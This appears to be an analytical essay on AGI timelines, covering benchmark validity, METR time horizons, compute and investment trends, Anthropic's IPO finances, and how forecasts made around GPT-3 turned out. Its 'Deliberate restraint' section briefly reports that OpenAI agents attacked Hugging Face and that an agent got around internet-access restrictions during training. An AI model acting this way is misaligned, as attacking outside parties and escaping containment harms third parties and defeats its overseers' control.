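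Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A reading test in tiny print has poor construct validity because it partly measures eyesight. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found frequent weaknesses in how benchmarks define an ability, choose tasks and support claims from the scores. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models.

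The doubtful step in the time horizon argument is inferring a task's difficulty from its length. METR's human testers usually start without knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who works on that code every day may need far less time. Witkin also argues that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. If those times were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would not change. The trend would be wrong only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones.

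In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects to METR's use of a 50% success rate. He thinks reliability is the models' central problem. METR replies that it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% one. Marcus also suspects that recent gains come more from tools such as code interpreters than from larger models. If so, the chart still shows what AI systems can do, but it is poor evidence that scaling alone produced the improvement.

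Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each unit means the same gain in ability, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Benchmarks can rank models, but on his view they can't show whether one step was larger than another. Epoch AI designed the ECI to be linear, so that going from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as going from 100 to 110, but Epoch warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

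If Lewis is right, nobody can tell from these charts alone whether AI progress is speeding up. Forecasters can avoid much of the difficulty by predicting something with natural units, such as hours of work or the share of projects that a client accepts, but this requires evidence from actual work.

### Comparing scores with work

The developer study that Patel raised with Amodei was a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce the time by 24% and afterwards thought it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. A tool can therefore do very well on coding tests without helping experts working on code they know well.

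In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no benefit. Some developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid part of the gain. Newer tools had therefore likely made developers faster, but METR could no longer measure the effect well.

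Another METR study examined code quality. SWE-bench accepts any change that passes its tests, but the maintainers of a real project also decide what to include. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed, because of poor quality or departures from the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). A second round of changes can often fix such faults, so half the value isn't necessarily lost, but SWE-bench clearly counts some unfinished work as finished.

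Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 were designed to resemble paid work more closely, and their results differed widely. For GDPval, OpenAI collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and asked other professionals to compare AI and human work without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human expert in almost 48% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 complete freelance projects, such as animations, architectural designs and games. The best agent at launch produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

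Later models have scored higher on both tests, so neither figure is current as of late 2026. The two results are still worth comparing because the agents came from the same period. In GDPval, the agent gets a clear brief and the necessary files, and has to produce one piece of work. A freelance project has more parts, often mixes several file formats, and fails if any important part is unusable. Agents from the same period can therefore appear about as good as an expert or almost never good enough, depending on the work chosen for the test.

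Models still start with low scores on newer tests of this kind. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), produced for the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers fields such as chip design, law and biology. The best model tested scored 12% in November. Given what happened with ARC-AGI-3, a low starting score may not last.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures released by OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at their researchers' real tasks, rather than invented ones. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those charts would predict.

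Part of this gap arises because METR's task times come from testers who lack context. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the exact field might be up to ten times faster, and correcting for a tenfold difference would leave a gap of only three or four times. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. As models improve, researchers may give them harder problems of the same nominal length, which would hold down the success rate. Still, the slow growth is a more serious challenge to short timelines than the gap, because exponential growth would soon close a constant gap.

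METR has also compared what people and AI agents achieve with the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, though this estimate is very uncertain because it comes partly from interviews with two contributors. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a highly optimised record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer models did well on small budgets but, unlike people, could not turn more money into more progress.

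Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that, across the software industry, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. MIT Sloan reported their results in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Writing code is only one step in making something people use, so if the other steps take as long as before, much faster coding brings only slightly faster releases. The study doesn't show whether AI was unable to do those steps or whether people hadn't yet asked it to.

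### How forecasters reply

Forecasters with short timelines accept many of these criticisms but still rely on the trend. If a benchmark always exaggerates ability tenfold, models reach a given level on real work a little over three doublings later than the benchmark suggests, which is only about 13 months at four months per doubling. Even Naam notes that a hundredfold gap amounts to about seven doublings, or a little over two years. This reply assumes that real-world ability grows as fast as benchmark ability, which his figures from OpenAI give reason to doubt.

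Proponents of short timelines also revise their forecasts when benchmark results are disappointing, and benchmarks are more useful because their results can contradict what their users believe. By August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasons to think that time horizons might already have reached eight hours. But in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

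Some cite METR's November 2026 investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic as evidence that benchmark gains reflect general capability. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, models are already doing valuable work on AI research, one of the hardest problems there is. But METR measured the advance with a capability index built from benchmarks, so the finding cannot independently confirm that benchmarks track ability. Anthropic also had METR redact important parts of the evidence.

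The most common reply is that the economy adopts new technology slowly. Companies have to change their procedures, protect their data and decide who is responsible when a system makes a mistake. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade firms to hand over control. Short timelines are about when a capability first exists, so they are compatible with weak effects on jobs or software releases.

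Slow adoption explains the results of Demirer, Musolff and Yang better than the other results. The maintainers had seen the finished code when they rejected it, and researchers at OpenAI and Google were already using the models whose failures Naam counted. Distrust can also be a sensible response to such failures, in which case slow adoption is partly evidence about capability.

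## Growth in compute and investment

The last of the six beliefs is that compute and the investment that pays for it will keep growing. Even if larger training runs could produce AGI, they could do so soon only if companies can afford them and build the hardware. The belief covers four trends: the compute used in a single training run, the world's total supply of AI compute, the efficiency of algorithms, and the money spent. These have grown at different rates, so one can slow down while the others keep growing.

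### The 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known early measurement, estimated the compute used for well-known results from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year, for a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase.

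Better chips explained only part of this growth. According to OpenAI, the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. AlexNet needed about $1,000 worth of graphics cards, while the largest runs of 2018 used hardware costing several million dollars. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it could last several more years because the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware. Two months later, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

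The trend broke soon after OpenAI's analysis. A 2021 post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling of compute in the three years after the analysis, compared with about ten in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The count depended on rough estimates for a few large projects. An earlier estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was about twelve times higher than the post's and would have kept growth roughly on trend.

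### Rates since 2020

Growth since 2020 has been fast, but at about half the 2018 rate. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, with the estimate of algorithmic efficiency that Ord cites.

| Trend | Growth per year | Period | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in a frontier training run | 5 times | Since 2020 | 90% interval of 4 to 6 times, with little data on closed models after early 2025 |
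| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 | Growth may be slowing further |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | About 3 times | Depends on the study | Wide, because results depend on what researchers measure |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5 times | Recent years | Companies rarely publish costs |

The largest training run with a public compute estimate is the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 five years earlier, which works out to a little over fourfold growth a year. If the trend of fivefold annual growth has continued, the largest run in November 2026 would use around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The companies have not released enough information about their 2026 models for outsiders to check this.

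Part of the growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Frontier models should reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

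The world's total supply of AI compute is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold, but it has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive in large numbers.

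### The uncertain contribution of algorithms

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year while compute per run grows fivefold, the largest runs improve each year as if their compute alone had grown fifteenfold.

The efficiency estimate is much less certain than the compute estimate because improvements come irregularly. By DeepMind's original formula, for example, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of data to model size could match Gopher's loss with about 30% of Gopher's compute. That single change was worth more than a typical year's progress. The measured rate therefore depends on which years a study covers and on whether it measures loss, benchmark scores or the cost of running a model. In a three-year forecast, doubling efficiency annually multiplies it by 8, while quadrupling it annually multiplies it by 64.

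Efficiency also affects how much use people get from existing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A shortage of chips could slow progress in algorithms too, because researchers need compute to find better ones. Better algorithms may therefore not make up for the shortage. Epoch AI reports that final training runs account for only a minority of spending on research compute, which leaves a large share for experiments and other development work.

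### How quickly the costs compound

At fivefold growth a year, compute increases a hundredfold in just under three years. Costs grow more slowly because chips improve. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, spending 3.5 times as much each year buys about 5.2 times as much compute, which matches the measured trend.

If a training run costs $1 billion today and that cost triples every year, it would reach $243 billion in five years. If it grows 3.5-fold every year, it would reach $525 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the world's economic output last year as $118 trillion. Even with tripling, the cost would exceed that figure in eleven years, so the present trend has to end well before then.

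If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, increasing the supply of new computing power 2.5-fold each year requires spending to grow by about 68% a year. The four largest builders of data centres may spend roughly $740 billion in 2026. At that growth rate, their annual spending would reach about $2.1 trillion in 2028 and $5.9 trillion in 2030, the latter equal to 5% of current world output.

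Amodei's projection is similar. He told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026, and that tripling this every year would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. He estimates that each gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year, so 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. He expects AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10 or 20% a year, which is far too slow for compute to keep tripling annually for long.

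### A larger share of the world's chips

Laboratories have been able to expand their computing capacity faster than the world's chip supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) measures capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, growing roughly fourfold a year. The world's stock about tripled in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's operational capacity, and the five best-equipped laboratories probably had less than half. The newsletter describes these estimates as more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data.

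If two laboratories with a combined 20% share of the world's compute quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI calculates that continuing fourfold growth would then require total capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

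This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November, which says the trends in training compute, costs and data centres "appear set to continue through 2030". The newsletter gives the more detailed argument and identifies a specific point at which growth should slow. A developer could delay that point for its largest model by moving compute from experiments or serving customers into the final training run, but only until the run uses most of the company's compute.

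### Capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined forecasts for this capital spending over the whole year rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then fell to $720–740 billion in October. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, and that its finance chief told analysts demand still exceeded supply.

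Together, these companies can no longer pay for all their capital spending with the cash from their operations. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to −$45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion, so the four together spent about $27 billion more than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page had projected in June that the largest cloud companies would reach this point in the third quarter.

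They can borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and raised $12.4 billion from shares in that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. But investors have become less patient. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value the day after it published its results, even though Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled.

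LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they bring in. That is about 60% above the four companies' 2026 forecasts. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, it would buy about 2.4 times as much new computing power as in 2026. Even the top of the estimated range would therefore only keep the chip supply growing at about its present rate.

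### Revenue at the laboratories

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, which provided unusually good evidence about a leading laboratory's finances. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million.

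Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure also fell relative to revenue, from 251% in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, before rising to 58% in the third. The company's operating loss in the third quarter was only 3% of revenue. About $94 billion of its $104 billion net loss over nine months was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

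Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its revenue. It has agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half falls due through 2030, and much of the rest extends to 2045. In the year to September 2027, $70.7 billion is due, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue of $68 billion at its third-quarter rate. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examined seven large contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount, even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers are under no such obligation.

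Amodei had described this danger to Patel in February. A laboratory has to order data centres a year or two in advance. If it buys $1 trillion of compute a year expecting $1 trillion in revenue and earns only $800 billion, it goes bankrupt. He said this was why Anthropic bought less compute than his own forecasts of AI progress seemed to justify. So even a company that firmly expects AGI soon may invest as if AGI might arrive a year or two later than it expects.

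Anthropic can cover its near-term bills. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion in November, including proceeds from a private sale to business partners.

OpenAI's finances are harder to assess. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, but the $16 billion figure for 2025 comes from media reports. Some reports about Anthropic have also not been publicly confirmed, including a Financial Times report of a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, which Reuters could not verify.

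### Power and construction

The largest data centres now approach a gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes. A site that size takes about two years to build, so companies must already be planning most of the large sites that will open by the end of 2028. The reported generator agreement suggests laboratories are starting to arrange their own electricity instead of waiting for the grid.

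Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much, but the past trend would bring a fourfold increase by then. Another company may open a larger site first, or developers may spread a training run over several sites.

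Over the next two years, electricity therefore looks more like a cause of delays than a fixed ceiling. It may be a harder limit by the end of the decade, since Amodei's 300 gigawatts would supply 300 million American homes, far more than exist.

### Chips and memory

An AI processor needs fast memory beside it, or it sits idle much of the time until data arrives. Manufacturers make this high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips, then join the stacks to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of processors themselves did not.

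Manufacturers can relieve such bottlenecks by building more factories and designing better chips. The total computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because each chip was more powerful. But demand has grown too. By May, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% during the year, which would be unlikely if there were plenty of spare chips.

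### Data

Under Chinchilla's rule, training data should grow with the square root of compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore calls for about 2.2 times as much data each year, or 11 times as much after three years, which is far faster than people write new text.

The limit on data is less rigid than the others because developers can repeat text, have models generate more, or put the extra compute into reinforcement learning, though each option has drawbacks. A shortage of good data would probably not stop companies from buying chips, but it could reduce what they gain from larger training runs.

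### Deliberate restraint

Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI interrupted training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September it announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during a training run.

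A two-week pause has little effect on the long-run trend, because compute growing fivefold a year rises by only about 6% in two weeks. The September pause could have mattered more because OpenAI set no end date and made resumption depend on better safeguards. Users had GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so the pause did not prevent new releases for long, although this doesn't show when full training resumed.

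In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for a wider slowdown, arguing that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he pledged to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company had released two new versions of Claude ten days earlier.

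These proposals would slow model improvement more than chip purchases. A laboratory that postpones a training run can use the same hardware to serve customers or study safety, and most of Anthropic's large contracts require it to pay either way, which also makes restraint expensive. So far, deliberate pauses have caused short delays at individual companies, with no visible effect on the industry's spending. A coordinated slowdown could have a much larger effect, particularly if it lasted the year or two Amodei has in mind.

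### Whether investment is evidence

Sarma and colleagues treat investment as useful evidence for forecasters because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". A sceptic can answer that the bets are not independent. If several companies buy chips because they believe the same scaling curves and fear the same rivals, their spending adds little evidence beyond the curves themselves. Amodei told Patel that some competitors seemed not to understand the risks they were taking and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". He has an interest in making Anthropic look careful by comparison, but his remark suggests that some large orders may not rest on careful forecasts.

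Some of the money also circulates among the same companies. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, which all supply chips or computing to AI developers, took part in Anthropic's private share sale. A supplier's investment can help pay for purchases that the industry then records as demand. Other investors have become more cautious, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's first day of trading.

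The best reply is that customers are paying. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges based on use, so a customer who finds the models unhelpful can stop using them. But qualifying customers as a group spent about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Shared enthusiasm among investors cannot easily explain this increase, although some customers may be trying tools they will later drop.

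Revenue shows that existing models are worth paying for, but not that a model trained with ten times more compute would earn enough to cover its cost, and it is even weaker evidence that such a model would be close to AGI. Growth is also uneven. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026 but only about 1.5-fold between the second and third, to $16.9 billion. If it continued, even the slower rate would mean more than fourfold growth a year, which would pay for a lot more compute.

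### How many more years

The evidence supports about two more years of rapid growth, to roughly the end of 2028. Companies have signed the contracts, raised much of the money and begun building many of the sites, and the leading laboratories can still take a larger share of the world's chips. The total supply of compute will probably grow two to three times a year over that period. The compute used in the largest training runs could grow fivefold a year, but this is less certain because runs cannot keep getting longer and nobody outside the laboratories can confirm that the trend held in 2026. A sharp fall in revenue or investors' confidence could end the expansion sooner, because buyers might then be unable to pay, even under contracts they cannot cancel.

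After 2028, continued growth at these rates would require trillions of dollars a year, and most of that money would have to come from AI revenue. Without that revenue, compute will still increase. If spending stayed constant and chips kept improving at their recent rate, each year's purchases would provide about 1.5 times as much computing power as the previous year's.

If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year for the four years to 2030, it would increase 625-fold. If growth slowed to a doubling each year after the first two years, the increase would be 100-fold.

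## How the forecasts made around GPT-3 turned out

Between 2020 and 2022, believers in scaling and sceptics wrote down what they expected larger language models to do, and most of those forecasts can now be checked. They are a stricter test of the scaling view than any explanation of past progress, because nobody could adjust them afterwards to fit the results.

### The forecasters and the grading rule

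Gwern made forecasts in his 2020 essay and in a May 2022 follow-up that looked two years ahead, and he has since added notes to the follow-up admitting some of his mistakes. Three other people responded to GPT-3 within months. Andy Jones, an AI researcher, asked whether companies were about to build far larger models. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) and Hippke's *Predictions for GPT-N* (2020) extended the trends in GPT-3's benchmark scores. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of the next five years. The main sceptic here is nostalgebraist, whose 2021 essay also appears in the earlier discussion of prediction and compression.

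The table grades each forecast on whether the predicted outcome happened, whether it came on time, and whether scale caused it. Scale counts as the cause if the result came mainly from larger models, more data or more compute in pretraining. When a forecast is ambiguous, the table follows *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay on AI progress by what a careful reader would have understood at the time, even if another reading is easier to defend now.

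| Forecast | Outcome | Date | Scale as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern, 2020: loss keeps falling, to about 1.24 at 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | Right direction, number probably too low | None given | Yes |
| Gwern, 2020: WinoGrande falls by 10 trillion parameters | Unclear, because leading laboratories stopped publishing model sizes | None given | Unclear |
| Gwern, 2020: GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race | Wrong | None given | Not relevant |
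| Jones, 2020: GPT-3 triggers projects 100 times larger within months | Roughly right | Wrong by about two years | Not relevant |
| Finnveden, 2020: average benchmark scores follow a smooth curve as loss falls | Right for PaLM and, after a refit, GPT-4 | None given | Mostly |
| Hippke, 2020: about half of the tested skills gain little from larger models | Partly right | None given | Partly |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 | 19 right, 9 partly right, 7 wrong | Counted in the outcome | Mixed |
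| Nostalgebraist, 2021: larger models will not be smart in any new way | Wrong about later systems, unsettled for pretraining alone | None given | Unclear |
| Nostalgebraist, 2021: GPT-4 will still write absurdities, but less often | Right, but easy to satisfy | Right | Mostly |
| Gwern, 2022: step-by-step reasoning brings further large gains | Right | Right | Only partly |
| Gwern, 2022: video generation is the next problem to fall | Right | Roughly right | Mostly |
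| Gwern, 2022: automated mathematics may be close to a breakthrough | Right | Late | Only partly |
| Gwern, 2022: parameter counts stop growing at PaLM's size | Right, as far as outsiders can tell | Right | No |
| Gwern, 2022: the largest vision models resist adversarial examples | Not shown | Wrong | Not relevant |
| Gwern, 2022: no major progress in self-driving cars | Wrong | Wrong | Not relevant |
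| Gwern, 2022: large firms are too frightened to let the public use their models directly | Wrong | Wrong | Not relevant |

### A loss forecast in mixed units

Gwern's most precise forecast came from extending GPT-3's fitted loss curve to a model with a thousand times as much compute:

2.57 × (3.64 × 10⁶)^−0.048 ≈ 1.24 nats per token.

That is 28% below GPT-3's 1.73. He thought the curve might continue this far before returns shrank more sharply.

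Grok 4's training run passed a thousand times GPT-3's compute in 2025, but outsiders have no comparable loss figure for it. As an indirect check, Chinchilla's formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for GPT-3 and about 1.79 for a well-balanced model with a thousand times the compute, a fall of only 11%. Its absolute values are not comparable with those of Gwern's curve, because the two formulas come from models with different training text and different ways of splitting text into tokens. But Gwern's curve has no floor, and it probably overstated how far the loss would fall.

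Gwern made a separate mistake when he compared GPT-3 with GPT-2. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. He started from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, which means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.32, which gives the loss in bits. The natural logarithm is 2.30, which gives it in nats, so the loss actually fell by about 25%.

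Even the corrected figure compares losses measured on different test texts. Finnveden's chart avoids this by using GPT-3's own test set, on which a model about the size of GPT-2 had a loss of 2.2. A loss of 1.73 is 21% lower.

Gwern had asked what another fall of about 30% would bring, if GPT-3 had gained so much from a fall of 50%. With the units corrected, the fall he predicted was larger than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the mistake made his case look weaker. Chinchilla's formula, however, puts both falls at about 11%. Nostalgebraist also quoted the 50% figure in his reply to the enthusiasts, which suggests that neither side had checked it.

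### Benchmark scores

OpenAI had tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on dozens of benchmarks. Finnveden sorted the results into 11 categories and rescaled them so that random guessing scored 0 and his estimate of the best possible performance scored 1. He plotted these scores against each model's loss instead of its size, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones. He then fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to estimate how much compute each further fall in loss would take.

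Most categories improved at surprisingly similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and a set of questions written to fool language models. Finnveden preferred the S-curves as a central guess, but thought they were more likely to be too low than too high.

He could first test his forecasts when Google published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he found that PaLM's average score fell on the trend he had fitted to GPT-3 alone. PaLM scored above the trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. It was on trend for common sense and reading, and below trend for answering factual questions, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to.

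In 2023 Finnveden added GPT-4, which OpenAI had tested on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he used. Its average was also on trend. GPT-4 was above the curve on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles of the same name. It was on the curve for HellaSwag, which covers everyday events, but below it on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. By then he had refitted his curves to include PaLM and had switched to Chinchilla's scaling laws, so the GPT-4 result supports his method more than the exact curve he drew in 2020.

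An average that falls on the trend may also mean that scale improved performance slightly less than Finnveden had forecast. Google said it had improved its training methods since GPT-3, and OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4. Finnveden expected such improvements to push both companies' models above a curve that accounted only for scale.

Gwern guessed from the same published graphs that models would solve WinoGrande and many other benchmarks by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. Nobody can grade this forecast properly, because parameter count soon became a poor measure of scale. After Chinchilla, developers put more of their compute into training data, so a model could improve a great deal without getting bigger.

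Hippke was less optimistic. He looked at how GPT-3's results on 63 tests changed with model size, judging most of the curves by eye. He concluded that about half of the skills, including those behind LAMBADA and HellaSwag, would probably not improve much, while others, such as arithmetic, trivia and SuperGLUE, would. PaLM's results partly fit his forecast. The model did well on SuperGLUE and fell below trend on completing passages, but it also fell below trend on factual questions, which he had expected to keep improving.

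A reader pointed out a weakness in Hippke's method. On LAMBADA and some of the other tests where he saw a plateau, GPT-3 was already close to human or perfect scores. A curve may flatten only because scores have little room left to rise, while the underlying skill continues to improve.

Lourie and colleagues found that scores on single tasks are also much less predictable than average loss, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the same. Finnveden's forecasts held up better than Hippke's mainly because he relied on the average.

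Finnveden also predicted that a model able to master all of these benchmarks would still be much worse than people at many important tasks, although developers could easily adapt it to work such as customer service, scheduling and research assistance. That looks right so far. Models had mastered most of these benchmarks well before the autumn of 2025, when agents still failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. His benchmark forecast was therefore compatible with a wide range of dates for AGI.

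### Who would pay, and who would dare

Jones thought the world might be in an "overhang", a period in which people could already build a much more powerful system but had not realised it. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in compute and $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and the same on capital investment. He judged that one of them could easily spend $1 billion on a model 100 times larger, and expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects at companies like Google and Facebook, with timelines "measured in months".

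Jones was right that the money existed, but companies spent it later than he expected. PaLM came out almost two years after GPT-3 and used only eight times its compute. GPT-4 was the first model close to his target, at roughly 65 to 70 times GPT-3's compute, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, 32 months after he wrote. Work on it began earlier, so his forecast was closer to the date of the project than to the date of the release.

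Jones also thought that after a thousandfold increase, investment would keep growing if the resulting model was clearly better than people at a wide range of economic activities. If it wasn't, he hoped that progress would slow to the pace of the 2010s. When training runs reached that scale in 2025, models were nowhere near clearly better than people at most paid work, yet the largest technology companies kept increasing their capital spending. Jones had not allowed for models useful enough to justify more spending but still far from replacing most workers.

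Gwern made the opposite mistake in 2020, when he thought few organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Later in the same essay he asked whether GPT-3 would start one, and in October 2025 he added the answer, "Roughly, yes." By his account, the change was well under way by May 2022, when several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, and DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling.

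In 2022 Gwern predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. The companies would use the models quietly, for example to rank search results, while start-ups produced the striking applications. Six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google and others, alarmed by its popularity, hurried to release their own chatbots. In the follow-up, Gwern calls his forecast "the most important wrong prediction", but says he does not feel bad about it because such moments are impossible to predict.

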